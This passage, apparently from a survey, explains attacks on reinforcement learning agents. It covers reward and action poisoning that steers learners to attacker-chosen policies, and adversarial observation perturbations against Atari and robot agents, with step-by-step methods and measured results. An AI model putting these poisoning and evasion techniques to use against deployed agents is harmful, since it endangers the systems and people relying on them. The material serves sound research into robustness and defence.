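The theory does not determine whether an attack can succeed when Δ is between Δ₂ and Δ₃. For actions A and B, with γ = 0.9 and no margin, the formulas give a safe limit of 0.02 and guarantee a successful attack above 0.38. Yet an attacker who lowers A and raises B by equal amounts needs to change each by only slightly more than 0.2. Attacks in the chain also worked with Δ at 0.1, below the 0.132 that guarantees success.

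A fixed attack always changes the reward for a given move in the same way. The attacker has to wait for the agent to reach each state where the attacker wants a different action, and the theoretical limit on this wait grows exponentially with the number of states. An adaptive attack also takes into account the agent's current Q-table. The attacker picks a distant state, rewards the agent for moving towards it, and changes the agent's preferred action there. The attacker then does the same for a nearer state while protecting what the agent has already learned. If the attacker wants a different action in only a few states, the time needed is polynomial in the size of the environment.

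Over 100,000 rounds in the chain, the agent's Q-table disagreed with the target for 9,430 rounds under the fixed attack and about 30 under the adaptive one. But the fixed attack could change each reward by at most 0.2, while the adaptive attack could change it by up to 1. In a fairer comparison on chains of 3 to 12 states, every attack had a limit of 2. The number of rounds of disagreement grew roughly exponentially with chain length under the best fixed attack and linearly under the adaptive attacks. With a limit of 0.1, however, the adaptive attacks were no better than the fixed ones, because such small reward changes could not steer the agent. Adaptive attacks also require the attacker to read the victim's Q-table at every step, which for a deep network would mean white-box access throughout training.

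### Why some environments resist

If a learner stores each action's value separately, an attacker can corrupt the estimate for one action without affecting the others. Many learners instead describe actions by shared features, so evidence about one action changes the estimates for others. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* analyses this case for linear Markov decision processes, in which the rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features. A tabular process is the special case in which every state–action pair has its own feature.

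The paper gives an exact test for whether an attack can succeed with little poisoning. The test searches for new reward weights that make the target action best by the largest possible gap in every state the target policy visits. These weights must stay within a fixed size and leave the rewards for target actions unchanged. If the largest gap is positive, an attacker can make any low-regret learner follow the target policy in nearly every episode, using a total amount of poisoning that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. If the gap is zero or negative, there is at least one standard learner for which any successful attack requires poisoning that grows at least in proportion to the number of episodes.

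Actions A and B can illustrate both cases. Suppose the learner represents A by the number 1 and B by 0.6, and predicts each action's reward by multiplying its number by a single estimated weight. The true weight is 1. If the attack leaves B's reward at 0.6, the learner must estimate the weight as 1 and predict a reward of 1.0 for A. The largest gap is therefore 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4, so the attack fails the test.

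Each uncorrupted reward for B pulls the weight back towards 1, counteracting any severe penalties the attacker imposes on the few occasions when the agent tries A. B looks better than A only if the weight is negative. With 9,900 uncorrupted rewards for B, an ordinary least-squares fit gives a negative weight only if the changes to A's rewards total more than 3,664. The attacker needed changes totalling only 50 when the learner stored A and B separately. The environment is the same in both cases, so the resistance comes from how the learner represents it and from the attacker's choice of target.

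The paper checks the prediction on three simulated control tasks, using networks trained to produce approximately linear representations. Because training involves randomness, the same task could yield a vulnerable or a resistant representation. For each task, the attack was run on 100 representations that the test classed as vulnerable and 100 that it classed as resistant. It reached its goal in 97–100% of the vulnerable ones and failed in 88–93% of the resistant ones. These results support using the test to predict whether a learned representation is vulnerable, but the proof gives no guarantee for the original, non-linear tasks.

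### Attacking an unknown learner in an unknown environment

Most of these attackers know the environment's rules, and some also know how the learner works. An attacker without this knowledge has to learn from what it observes or rely on assumptions about how agents behave.

In *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021) study an attacker that targets a series of agents without knowing their algorithms. The attacker can observe each agent's actions but not its internal workings. It also starts with no knowledge of the environment, and makes up for what it doesn't know by interacting with the agents. Their attack, U2, provably comes close to the performance of the best white-box attack, but it requires a series of learners.

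*When Can You Poison Rewards?* also includes an attack for linear environments with unknown parameters. The attacker first supplies rewards that steer the agent towards the target policy, and uses the resulting play to estimate what it needs. It then penalises other actions. If the first stage lasts for about √T of T episodes, the total cost grows roughly as T^(3/4), so running 16 times as many episodes raises the cost about eightfold. The attacker must still know the features, and the guarantee covers only a particular family of learners under several technical conditions.

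Liu and Lai (2021) studied the poisoning of actions. In this approach, as summarised in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), the attacker changes the agent's action before the environment applies it, and learns how to attack from interaction. Suppose the earlier example has a third action, C, with a reward of 0.2. Each time the agent chooses A, the attacker carries out C instead, so the agent records a reward of 0.2 for A and comes to prefer B. If the agent tries A 100 times, the attack takes 100 substitutions. Without C, the attacker could carry out B in place of A, but this would only produce a tie. To put B ahead, the attacker would also have to carry out A when the agent chose B, and the agent chooses B in most rounds. The attacker therefore needs to learn which actions are bad enough to use as substitutes.

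Xu, Qu and Rabinovich (2022), in *Spiking Pitch Black*, developed a "double black-box" attack on the victim's environment. The attacker can adjust physical settings, such as terrain height or wind strength, but does not know how they affect the environment or how the victim learns. A neural network compresses the victim's observed states and actions into a short list of numbers. It is trained so that two other networks can use these numbers to predict the victim's next action and the next state. The attacker compares the numbers with those for the behaviour it wants, then uses a strategy trained by reinforcement learning to decide what to change next.

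In a grid of hilly terrain, the attack worked about as well as one with full knowledge. Training the attack strategy took about 23 hours on a graphics processor, 19% longer than the full-knowledge attack. A heavier penalty on altering the terrain reduced the measured change from 45% to 40%, but training took 800 episodes instead of 300. In LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the attacker used wind to teach agents to hover near a flag instead of landing. Strategies trained on one algorithm also worked on others, though an agent using a basic policy-gradient method took ten rounds of attack, compared with two or three for DQN and PPO agents.

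The "double black-box" attacker needs more than the label suggests. To train its strategy, it has to attack stand-in victims over many training runs in an environment that it can reset, and it needs recordings of the desired behaviour in the unaltered environment. The LunarLander results depend partly on the attacker's own network, because Xu and colleagues counted an attack as successful when that network's summaries of the actual and desired behaviour were at least 90% similar.

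### An attack that assumes only a competent learner

*Universal Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Singh, 2025) describes an attack that requires no knowledge of the learner. It relies only on the assumption that an efficient learner mostly takes optimal or nearly optimal actions during training. The attack subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the agent departs from the target policy. The penalty is a fixed amount, Δ, for discrete actions, and is proportional to the distance from the target action for continuous ones, such as the forces on a robot's joints. The attacker does not need to estimate the true rewards or dynamics.

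The preprint version, *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), bounds the total change to the rewards. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − p, the agent's average distance from the best action is at most δ. If the penalties make the target policy best, the total change over T steps is at most (δ + p) × T × Δ. For actions A and B, with δ + p = 1%, T = 10,000 and Δ = 0.5, the bound is 50, the same as the total change from lowering A's reward.

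Xu and Singh tested the attack on DQN in MountainCar, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and on TD3, an algorithm for continuous actions, in a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah. With a large enough penalty, both agents learned to act much like the target policies, which ranged from random to expert. Xu and Singh also tried rewarding target actions as well as penalising the others. This version had to corrupt the reward at every step, so when they capped the total corruption, it reached the cap early and the uncorrupted rewards that followed undid its effect.

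But the attacker must choose Δ without knowing the rewards. If it subtracts only 0.3 from A's reward of 1.0, A still gives a higher reward than B, and the agent learns what it would have learned without the attack. Very small penalties also had little effect in the experiments. When Xu and Singh capped the total corruption, they allowed changes of up to 3 per step in MountainCar, where the standard reward is −1 per step, so the total stayed low mainly because the attack altered few rewards. The attacker must also supply the target policy, and Xu and Singh produced their medium and expert targets by training in the environment.

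An attacker can make an agent perform badly without choosing a specific policy for it to learn. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) made agents learn low-performing policies by corrupting the rewards in a small fraction of training steps, without knowing the agents' learning algorithm or the environment's dynamics. For agents trained on fixed datasets, *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an attack that also doesn't require knowing how the victim learns.

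### Where deep networks depart from the theory

The thresholds for Q-learning assume the agent tries every action in every state repeatedly and its learning rate shrinks over time. A Pong agent sees only a tiny fraction of the possible screen images and has to generalise to the rest. Even in their small chain, Zhang and colleagues kept the learning rate at 0.9 throughout, so their experiments illustrate the theory under conditions its theorems do not cover.

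Generalisation could help or hinder an attacker. A penalty in one state may spread to similar states that the attacker never touched, so the attacker needs to change the rewards less. But the penalty may also lower the value of the target action, as in the example with one shared weight. The linear test can distinguish these cases when the features are fixed, but a deep network's features change during training, partly in response to the poisoned rewards.

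The guarantees on attack cost during learning depend on the victim having low regret, and standard deep methods such as DQN and PPO have no general guarantee of this. Xu and Singh's assumption is easier to apply, and the success of their attack supports it indirectly on the tasks they tried. However, an attacker cannot use it to predict whether a new agent will learn the poisoned task. A network that fails to learn it may miss the attacker's target and still perform badly at its original task. Many deep agents also keep exploring at a constant rate. If an agent chose A in 1% of rounds forever, a penalty of 0.5 each time would add an average of 0.005 per round to the attack cost, so the total would grow in proportion to time.

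The safe limits also offer little protection in long tasks. With γ = 0.99, Δ₁ is only 0.005 times the smallest lead of a best action over the second-best. In Pong, that lead is close to zero when the ball is far away, so the limit is close to zero too. A larger change may still do no harm, because the formula only guarantees safety below the limit and doesn't predict harm above it.

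## Experiments with full access to the agent

An attacker with white-box access can change all the numbers in an observation at once in the most damaging direction. Researchers have tested such attacks since 2017, mainly on Atari games and simulated robots. The agents in these tests have finished training, and the attacker alters only their observations.

### One step along the gradient

Suppose a network is linear, so its score for "up" in Pong is a weighted sum of the input numbers, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, and the attacker may change each input by at most ε. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker subtracts ε from every input with a positive weight and adds ε to every input with a negative one. Each change lowers the score, and together they lower it by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values.

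If the weights on the Pong agent's 28,224 input numbers have an average size of 0.05 and ε is 0.001, the attack lowers an action's score by 28,224 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 1.41, although each input contributes only about 0.00005. Scores are usually turned into probabilities with the softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. If the scores start at 2.0 for "up" and 1.0 for "down", and the attack lowers only the score for "up", the probability of "up" falls from 73% to 40%. Changes of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel out. If every weight has a size of exactly 0.05, they typically shift the score by 0.0084, which is 168 times less.

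Deep networks are not linear, but many are close to linear over small regions, and there the gradient plays the part of the weights. The fast gradient sign method uses this approximation. Huang and colleagues applied it to policies by defining a loss

J = −log π(a\*|x),

where x is the observation and a\* is the action the network prefers when it sees x. The loss rises as a\* becomes less probable. The attacker computes the gradient of J with respect to the input, keeps only the sign of each entry, and adds

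η = ε × sign(∇ₓJ)

to the observation. The method assumes that the preferred action is a good one, which is reasonable for a well-trained agent.

Computing a gradient-based attack on a DQN agent takes an extra step. The agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, and a tiny change to one pixel almost never alters which action that is, so the loss is flat and its gradient is zero. Huang and colleagues solved this by applying a softmax to the Q-values. Q-values of 1.0 and 0.8, for example, become probabilities of 55% and 45%, and the attacker can then use the gradient to close the gap. The softmax is used only to compute the attack. The agent still takes the action with the highest Q-value, so in this example the attacker has to overcome a difference of only 0.2.

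### The first results

Huang and colleagues tested the attack on Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained agents with DQN, A3C and TRPO. A3C, which runs several copies of the agent in parallel, and TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, both learn action probabilities. All the agents had the same network architecture. For each game and method, they trained five policies, kept up to three of the best, and averaged the return over ten episodes.

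Every combination of game and training method was vulnerable. In many cases, an l-infinity budget of 0.001 cut the return by half or more. At the same ε, l1 perturbations, which change a few pixels a lot, did the most damage. The attacks remained partly effective when the attacker computed the perturbation on a different policy. The study was small, and for some combinations, such as Seaquest with A3C, only one policy was good enough to test.

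Random noise does far less damage than gradient perturbations of similar size. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, attacked an A3C agent that played Pong from 42-by-42-pixel images. Noise of up to 0.02 per pixel barely affected the agent, and severe damage required about 0.05. Gradient perturbations, tested at 0.001 and 0.005, succeeded at far lower levels. Kos and Song also mapped the agent's choices around a single frame and found that small changes to the image switched the action back and forth. Some of these switches were harmless, because Pong has six actions but only three distinct effects (up, down and stay). The map was still fragmented after they merged the duplicates.

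It is less clear whether some training methods produce more robust agents. Huang and colleagues found DQN the most vulnerable, especially to l-infinity attacks on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also found DQN more vulnerable than A3C in most of their five games, with Pong the exception. A3C usually scores higher, so they suggested that stronger agents may be more robust. Later tests by Sun and colleagues fit that explanation poorly. Their DQN agent averaged 10,650 points in Seaquest and lost 78% of them at an attack budget of ε = 0.0005. Their agent trained with A2C, a close relative of A3C, averaged 1,752 points, yet they attacked it with ten times that budget.

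### What "imperceptible" means

Papers often describe these perturbations as imperceptible. At ε = 0.001 this is true because an 8-bit image cannot store a change that small, so a person who inspected the image would see a clean one. The attacker therefore has to write to the network's input instead.

Huang and colleagues' results at 0.001 are no evidence for their suggestion that someone might paint marks on a road to confuse a self-driving car, since a camera would never record so slight a change. Many later experiments have the same limitation. Sun and colleagues used budgets between 0.0002 and 0.001 against all their DQN agents, which is too small to represent in an 8-bit image. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, considers it more realistic to manipulate what the environment shows the agent than to alter the agent's internal state.

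At larger budgets, people can see the change. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* shows images from a driving simulator with a budget of 15/255, or about 0.06. The noise is obvious, but the pedestrians are still in the right place. The paper's own attack, SHIFT, has no ε and generates a new image, which might leave out a pedestrian. The paper compares altered images with the originals using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. In Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road, a standard gradient attack at 15/255 scored 0.75, while one version of SHIFT scored 0.999 and lowered the agent's return further. A small ε therefore doesn't guarantee that a change is hard to see, or that a less visible change couldn't do as much harm.

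People don't look at joint angles and velocities, so human perception can't guide the choice of perturbation budget for these observations. In the paper that introduced the state-adversarial decision process, Zhang and colleagues rescaled their simulated robots' readings and applied budgets from 0.05 to 1.5, the largest for a simulated arm called Reacher. If the rescaling gives each reading a standard deviation of 1, as is common, a budget of 1.5 is larger than most of the reading's normal variation. Without rescaling, a single budget covers different physical quantities, so 0.025 would mean 2.5 centimetres of body height, 1.4 degrees of joint angle or 2.5 centimetres per second of speed.

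A better yardstick would be the error of a working sensor and whether the readings agree with one another. For example, a joint's reported velocity should match the change in its reported angle. An l-infinity budget does not require this agreement, so a simple program could still detect a perturbation within the budget.

### Several smaller steps

The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient once, at the original observation. Because the network is not linear, the best direction may change before the perturbation reaches its full size. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and computes a new gradient before each one. After each step, the attacker clips any number that has moved more than ε from its original value back to that limit.

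Zhang and colleagues ran this attack with ten steps against DQN agents at ε = 1/255, which is one full brightness level in an 8-bit image. In Pong, the agent's average return fell from +21 to −21, and it lost every point in all 50 games. In Freeway the average return fell from 34 to 0, and in BankHeist, a maze game, from 1,308 to 56. The vulnerability therefore extends to changes large enough for an 8-bit image to store.

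### Choosing when to attack

Altering every frame gives a detector more chances to notice, and many of the changes are wasted. An episode of L steps offers 2^L ways to choose which frames to alter, too many to search. Lin and colleagues used a shortcut. At each step, they calculated

c(s) = (probability of the most preferred action) − (probability of the least preferred action)

and attacked only when c(s) was above a threshold. For DQN agents, they again used a softmax to get probabilities from the Q-values. In Pong, c is high when the ball is about to reach the agent's paddle and low when it is far away. When the attack went ahead, it pushed the agent towards its least preferred action.

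Lin and colleagues tried this on DQN and A3C agents in five games, changing each pixel by at most 0.007. On average, attacking 25% of the steps lowered the return as much as attacking all of them. The attacker altered fewer frames but needed the same access, because calculating c still required reading every frame and running the network on it.

Kos and Song used the agent's value function, which is high when the agent expects to score soon, to choose when to attack. Their attack altered about 120 frames per game. Altering every tenth frame changed about as many (125) but did much less damage. The value function is a cruder guide than c, because the value can be high when the next action does not matter. In Pong, for example, it is high when the ball has already passed the opponent's paddle and no move can affect the point.

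In their other experiment, they computed a new perturbation only every tenth frame and also added it to the next nine frames. This worked as well as computing one for every frame. At least in Pong, a perturbation does not have to be computed from the frame it is added to, so an attacker with a slow computer could still attack every frame.

### Luring the agent to a chosen state

Lin and colleagues also designed an "enchanting" attack, which steers the agent to a state the attacker has picked. It works as follows.

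1. The attacker trains a network to predict future game images from the current image and a sequence of actions. This does not require access to the victim.
2. The attacker samples 2,000 action sequences, keeps the 400 whose predicted final images are closest to the target, and samples again from the pattern they form. After a few rounds, the best sequence becomes the plan.
3. The attacker perturbs the current image so that the victim takes the first action in the plan.
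4. The game moves on, and the attacker makes a new plan from the new state, in case the victim did something else.

Only the third step uses the victim's weights. In three of the five games, the attack reached its target more than 70% of the time when the target was fewer than 40 steps away. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the prediction network made more mistakes.

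The test favored the attacker in some respects. Lin and colleagues created each target by playing random actions from the starting point, so the target was always reachable and not necessarily harmful. They measured success by the distance between the target image and the final one, which may be lenient for games in which most of the screen stays the same. The experiment still shows that an attacker can control a sequence of actions as well as spoil individual ones, but the paper did not test its example of steering a self-driving car into an obstacle.

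### Attacks on continuous control

A robot's policy outputs numbers, such as the force at each joint, so there is no "least preferred action" to aim for. The attacker can instead use a critic, a network that estimates Q(s, a). Starting from the true state s₀, the attacker changes the reported state ŝ step by step to lower

Q(s₀, π(ŝ)).

The policy receives the false state, but the critic must evaluate the resulting action at the true state, because the robot is actually in that state. Zhang and colleagues noticed that an earlier version of this attack gave the false state to both, and found that correcting this made the attack more successful.

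Even the corrected attack is limited by the critic's accuracy. PPO also learns only V, the value of a state, and not Q. Searching for a report with a low V finds a state that the critic rates as bad, but reporting it may not make the robot do anything harmful. Zhang and colleagues devised two attacks that do not use the victim's critic.

The first, maximal action difference, searches for the report that changes the action distribution the most. It needs only the policy. At the true state, the difference and its gradient are both zero, so the search has to start from a slightly randomised point. The method does not distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

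The second attack, robust Sarsa, trains a new critic from recordings of the victim's play. Sarsa is an established algorithm for learning the value of the actions an agent actually takes. The critic is trained to satisfy the Bellman equation, with an added penalty if its estimate changes sharply when the action changes slightly. Without the penalty, the attacker might exploit an error in the critic instead of a real weakness in the victim. The recordings must include rewards, and the attack also needs the victim's weights.

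The table gives average returns over 50 episodes for ordinary PPO agents controlling three simulated robots. The budget was 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.075 for the other two, after rescaling.

| Attack | Hopper (one leg) | Walker2d (two legs) | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,168 | 4,620 | 5,271 |
| Random noise | 2,915 | 4,480 | 5,648 |
| Victim's own critic | 1,799 | 4,589 | 5,495 |
| Maximal action difference | 1,505 | 4,469 | 1,140 |
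| Robust Sarsa | 779 | 914 | 1,036 |
| Robust Sarsa and maximal action difference combined | 734 | 927 | 884 |

A weak attack can make an agent seem more robust than it is. On Walker2d, an attack using only the victim's critic reduced the return by less than 1%, while robust Sarsa reduced the same agent's return by 80%. Changing the action as much as possible also had little effect on Walker2d but was very damaging on Humanoid.

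### A director and an actor

Except for the enchanting attack, these attacks treat each step separately, although the effects of perturbations compound over an episode (*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Sun and colleagues' attack, PA-AD, plans ahead by dividing the work between two components.

The "director" is a policy trained by reinforcement learning that observes the true state and chooses how the victim's behaviour should change. It chooses a specific action if the victim always takes its top-rated action, or a direction such as "less up, more down" if the victim samples its actions from a probability distribution. The "actor" is an optimisation procedure that uses the victim's weights to find an observation within the budget that moves the behaviour as far as possible in that direction. After the victim acts, the director learns from the victim's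 reward with the sign reversed.

Sun and colleagues prove that at least one of the worst attacks lies at the outer edge of what the budget allows. The attacker can therefore always push as far as possible, and the director only has to learn the direction. An optimal director with a perfect actor would produce the worst possible attack, but in practice both are approximate.

They tested the method on agents playing Atari games and averaged each result over 1,000 episodes. In the table, "one-step attack" means lowering the probability of the preferred action, as Huang and colleagues did.

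| Victim and game | ε | No attack | Random noise | One-step attack | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | −10 | −21 |
| DQN, RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 17,012 | 0 |
| DQN, Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 34 | 12 | 9 |
| DQN, Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 95 | 53 | 19 |
| A2C, Pong | 0.0005 | 20 | 20 | −4 | −13 |
| A2C, Breakout | 0.0005 | 356 | 355 | 86 | 44 |

Planning ahead made a large difference in RoadRunner and Boxing, but little in Freeway. On the simulated robots, PA-AD lowered Hopper's return from 3,167 to 160, compared with 794 for robust Sarsa. It lowered the return of Ant, a four-legged robot, to −2,580, while robust Sarsa left it with a small positive return. The exception was HalfCheetah, where a learned adversary that did not use the victim's weights lowered the return to −660, compared with −356 for PA-AD.

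### Attacks that use history or select their targets

Several attacks from 2025 and 2026 try to make successive perturbations work together, or to spend the budget on the readings that matter most.

SHIFT uses a diffusion model, a network that generates an image by removing noise in stages. The attacker trains it on ordinary play to produce a plausible next image from the last few images and actions. During the attack, the gradient of the victim's value function steers each stage towards an image that makes the victim act badly in the true state. A second network, trained to recognise ordinary images, keeps the result realistic. The attacker needs the victim's policy and value function, the true state at every step, and a clean copy of the environment.

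The attack has two versions. SHIFT-O starts from the true history and changes a detail, such as a pedestrian at a crossing. SHIFT-I starts from the false images it has already shown and continues that sequence, so that a car may appear to have passed the crossing before it gets there. With a quarter of the steps under attack, SHIFT-O lowered an ordinary DQN agent's return in Pong from +21 to −20.8. In the shooting game Doom, SHIFT-O at the same setting lowered the return only from 75 to 55, while SHIFT-I lowered it to −326. For SHIFT-I, however, the quarter counts only the steps at which it steers the images towards bad actions. It also replaces the images at the other steps, to keep the false sequence going.

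*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* trains a transformer to generate each perturbation from the previous states, actions and perturbations. The transformer looks back over 5, 10 and 20 steps at once to combine immediate effects with longer plans. In Breakout, this attack lowered the returns of four kinds of agent from 356–427 to 6–8, compared with 34–41 for the fast gradient sign method. In a football simulator, gradient attacks tended to make the player lose the ball, whereas the transformer tended to make the player pass it to an opponent.

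The transformer learns from recordings of earlier attacks, and its success depends on how effective those attacks were. Trained on gradient attacks that had cut the return by more than 80%, it reduced a DQN agent's score in Seaquest from 2,385 to 360. The score fell only to 2,326 when the recordings were of mostly ineffective random attacks. Overall, the transformer outperformed earlier methods that plan ahead by only about 3%, by the paper's own estimate.

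The same paper gives a reason to be careful with rankings of attacks. In its experiments on Breakout, PA-AD was weaker than the fast gradient sign method against all four agents, whereas Sun and colleagues had found PA-AD clearly stronger in that game. The two papers used different agents and different norms to limit the perturbations, so the results do not strictly conflict. But an attack that needs training can look weak if it is trained badly or used in an unsuitable setting.

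Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, examine which sensor readings to alter. In a preliminary test with a simulated wheeled robot, spreading the perturbation budget evenly over all the sensors caused small detours, but the robot still reached its goal. Concentrating the same budget on the forward-facing sensors sent it into hazards. Their attack, STAR, trains a network to divide the budget among the readings and uses the gradient to set the direction of each change.

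They tested STAR on two simulated four-legged robots, Aliengo and ANYmal. With ε = 0.025, Aliengo's average reward per step fell by 34%, compared with 13% for the fast gradient sign method and 26% for 20 steps of PGD. With ε = 0.1, ANYmal's fell from 1.141 to 0.714, or by 37%. (The paper gives 45%, apparently because it divided by Aliengo's reward instead of ANYmal's.)

These averages understate the attack's effect, because an episode ends when the robot falls, so the time it would have spent on the ground does not lower its average reward. ANYmal's rate of falls rose from 0.025% to 0.746% of control steps. At 100 steps per second, and counting each fall once, that is an increase from one fall every 40 seconds to one every 1.3 seconds.

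### An upper limit on harm

A white-box attacker can make every perturbation available to an attacker who knows less but can alter the same observations within the same budget. The best possible white-box attack therefore sets an upper limit on the harm that either could do. The experiments reached that limit in Pong and RoadRunner, where the agents got the lowest possible score. Elsewhere they only estimate the limit, which may be higher. In HalfCheetah, an attacker without the weights did more damage than the white-box attacker, so the estimate can be too low even with full access.

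The limit applies only to the stated budget, so it does not cover an attack such as SHIFT, which ignores ε, or an opponent who changes the game itself.

In these experiments, the attacker had the weights and the true state and could write to the network's input at any step, and most of the victims were trained without any defence. The fall from +21 to −21 in Pong shows how badly an agent can fail when attacked under those conditions. Estimating how often a deployed system would face such an attack requires separate evidence about who could obtain the weights and reach the input.

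## Experiments that take the attacker's knowledge away

An attacker without the victim's weights cannot directly compute how each pixel affects the chosen action. The attacker has to learn this from the victim's responses to chosen inputs, from another network, or by trial and error. Adding random noise requires none of this information, so if an attack does no better than noise of the same size, the attacker's knowledge is not helping.

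### Estimating the gradient from queries

Xiao and colleagues consider an attacker who can't see the victim's weights but can run it on any image and read its Q-values. The attacker estimates each pixel's effect on the loss by raising and lowering the pixel slightly. If raising a pixel from 0.50 to 0.51 gives a loss of 0.313, and lowering it to 0.49 gives 0.309, the slope is (0.313 − 0.309)/0.02 = 0.2. Once the attacker has a slope for every pixel, the fast gradient sign method works as it would with the weights. A single 84-by-84 image takes 14,112 queries, two per pixel.

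The pixels that matter most tend to lie close together, so the attacker can avoid measuring every pixel. The attacker measures some random pixels, keeps those with a slope above a threshold θ, measures their neighbours, and repeats. Ten rounds took about 1,230 queries per image, and 100 rounds took about 6,000. In TORCS, a driving simulator, this search did about as much damage as measuring every pixel. Near the original image, changing a pixel by ε shifts the loss by about ε times the pixel's slope, so skipping a pixel with a small slope weakens the attack only slightly. However, the search could miss a small, isolated object if no starting pixel lands near it.

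Even with ten rounds per image, attacking every frame of an agent that makes 15 decisions a second would take over 18,000 queries a second. Xiao and colleagues therefore computed one perturbation and reused it. They took the first k frames of an episode, kept the 20% with the most widely spread Q-values, and averaged the gradients to get a perturbation, which they added to every later frame. Ten frames were enough in Pong, but in the racing game Enduro, 160 worked better than 10 or 60. Random perturbations reused in the same way had little effect in TORCS. With k = 60 and 100 rounds per image, the attacker would make about 71,000 queries at the start and none afterwards.

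These attacks need the victim's scores, because the slope estimated from the chosen action alone is almost always zero. The attacker also needs a copy of the victim to query between moves, as in attacks on Go programs.

### Learning the attack by trial and error

A gradient estimate shows how to change the agent's next action, but not which changes will reduce its reward most over an episode. A learned adversary can discover this through play. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues treated the victim as part of the attacker's environment. Solving the attacker's problem exactly would yield the most damaging attack possible, and their algorithm approximates that solution with a neural network.

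1. The adversary network ν reads the true state s and draws a perturbation Δ at random from a distribution that it has learned.
2. The attacker adds Δ to s and clips the result so that no reading moves by more than ε.
3. The victim acts on the altered readings. The environment continues from the true state and returns the victim's reward r.
4. The attacker records s, Δ and the next state, with −r as its own reward.
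5. After a batch of steps, PPO adjusts ν so that perturbations followed by low victim returns become more likely. The attacker then collects another batch.

In its simplest form, the last step moves the adversary's weights φ in the direction

average of ∇φ log ν(Δ|s) × (sum of −r from that step onward).

The gradient gives the direction that makes Δ more likely, and the sum determines how far to move and whether to move along that direction or against it. The victim's network does not appear in the expression and affects the result only through the states and rewards its actions produce, so the attacker can run it as a black box.

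Zhang and colleagues compared this attack with five others on ordinary PPO agents controlling simulated robots. The table gives average returns over 50 episodes. "Snooping" is their version of Inkawhich and colleagues' attack, which computes perturbations on a stand-in network.

| Attack | Uses the victim's weights | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3,167 | 4,472 | 5,687 | 7,117 |
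| Random noise | No | 2,101 | 3,007 | 5,261 | 5,486 |
| Victim's own critic | Yes | 1,464 | 3,424 | 4,934 | 5,761 |
| Maximal action difference | Yes | 1,410 | 2,869 | 1,759 | 1,836 |
| Snooping | No | 2,234 | 2,786 | 3,668 | 1,637 |
| Robust Sarsa | Yes | 794 | 1,336 | 268 | 489 |
| Learned adversary | No | 636 | 1,086 | −872 | −660 |

The learned adversary does better because it accounts for the whole episode. Maximal action difference accounts for only the current action. Robust Sarsa's critic also accounts for later rewards, but it learns from the victim's ordinary play, so it estimates the harm from one bad action followed by normal behaviour. The learned adversary trains while its own attack continues, so it can choose a perturbation that does damage only in combination with later ones. On HalfCheetah, robust Sarsa mostly stopped the robot from moving forward, leaving a small positive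 return. The learned adversary made it run backwards, which takes a coordinated series of wrong actions.

The attacker learned by interacting with the victim instead of using its weights, but this required running the victim for many episodes. Zhang and colleagues also reported the lowest return across many training settings for both robust Sarsa and the learned adversary. On Walker2d, the returns under the two attacks differ by 250 points, but their standard deviations across episodes exceed 500, so the ranking there is uncertain. Access to the weights still helps an attacker who also plans. PA-AD, a later white-box attack by Sun and colleagues, drove Hopper and Ant to lower returns than these two attacks did.

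The robots in these tests supply few readings, at most 111 for Ant, so learning by trial and error is much easier than it would be with images. *SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) attacks simulated robots that work from camera images. The attacker trains a "shadow critic" to estimate the victim's return after it sees a given altered image. Because the attacker owns this critic, it can compute gradients through it and use them to train a second network that generates perturbations. Another network pushes the altered images to look natural.

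With ε at 8/255, a running robot's return was 1.6 under SEBA and 151 under projected gradient descent, which used the victim's weights. On a reaching task, the return was 0.3 under SEBA and 593 under a version of Zhang and colleagues' learned adversary adapted to images. In Atari games, PA-AD was stronger than SEBA. SEBA also trains a world model, a network that predicts the next image and reward, and takes four simulated steps for every real one. This reduces play in the real environment, but the attacker still has to run the victim on the simulated images to see how it would act. Once training ends, the attack makes no extra queries.

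### Training a surrogate in the same environment

An attacker who cannot run the victim may still be able to train a surrogate in the same game and rely on transfer. This can work even if the two networks agree only loosely. In the linear Pong example, where all the weights have the same size, a full white-box attack shifts a score by 1.41, while a perturbation with random signs typically shifts it by 0.0084. If the surrogate's gradient has the right sign for 60% of the inputs and the wrong sign for 40%, the attack keeps 20% of its effect. The score then shifts by 0.28, about 34 times the typical shift from random signs.

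In 2017, Huang and colleagues used Atari games to measure how much an attack weakens when the attacker doesn't have the victim's weights. They computed perturbations on one well-trained policy and applied them to another. The attack was weaker than one computed with the victim's weights when both policies were trained by the same algorithm, and even weaker when they were trained by different algorithms. It still lowered the return substantially in most games, especially when larger perturbations were allowed.

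The loss was much smaller for l1 perturbations, which change a few pixels a lot. For most combinations of game and algorithm, they worked nearly as well across algorithms as with full access. This is probably because agents trained on the same game depend on the same few pixels, such as those that show the ball, even if their weights otherwise differ.

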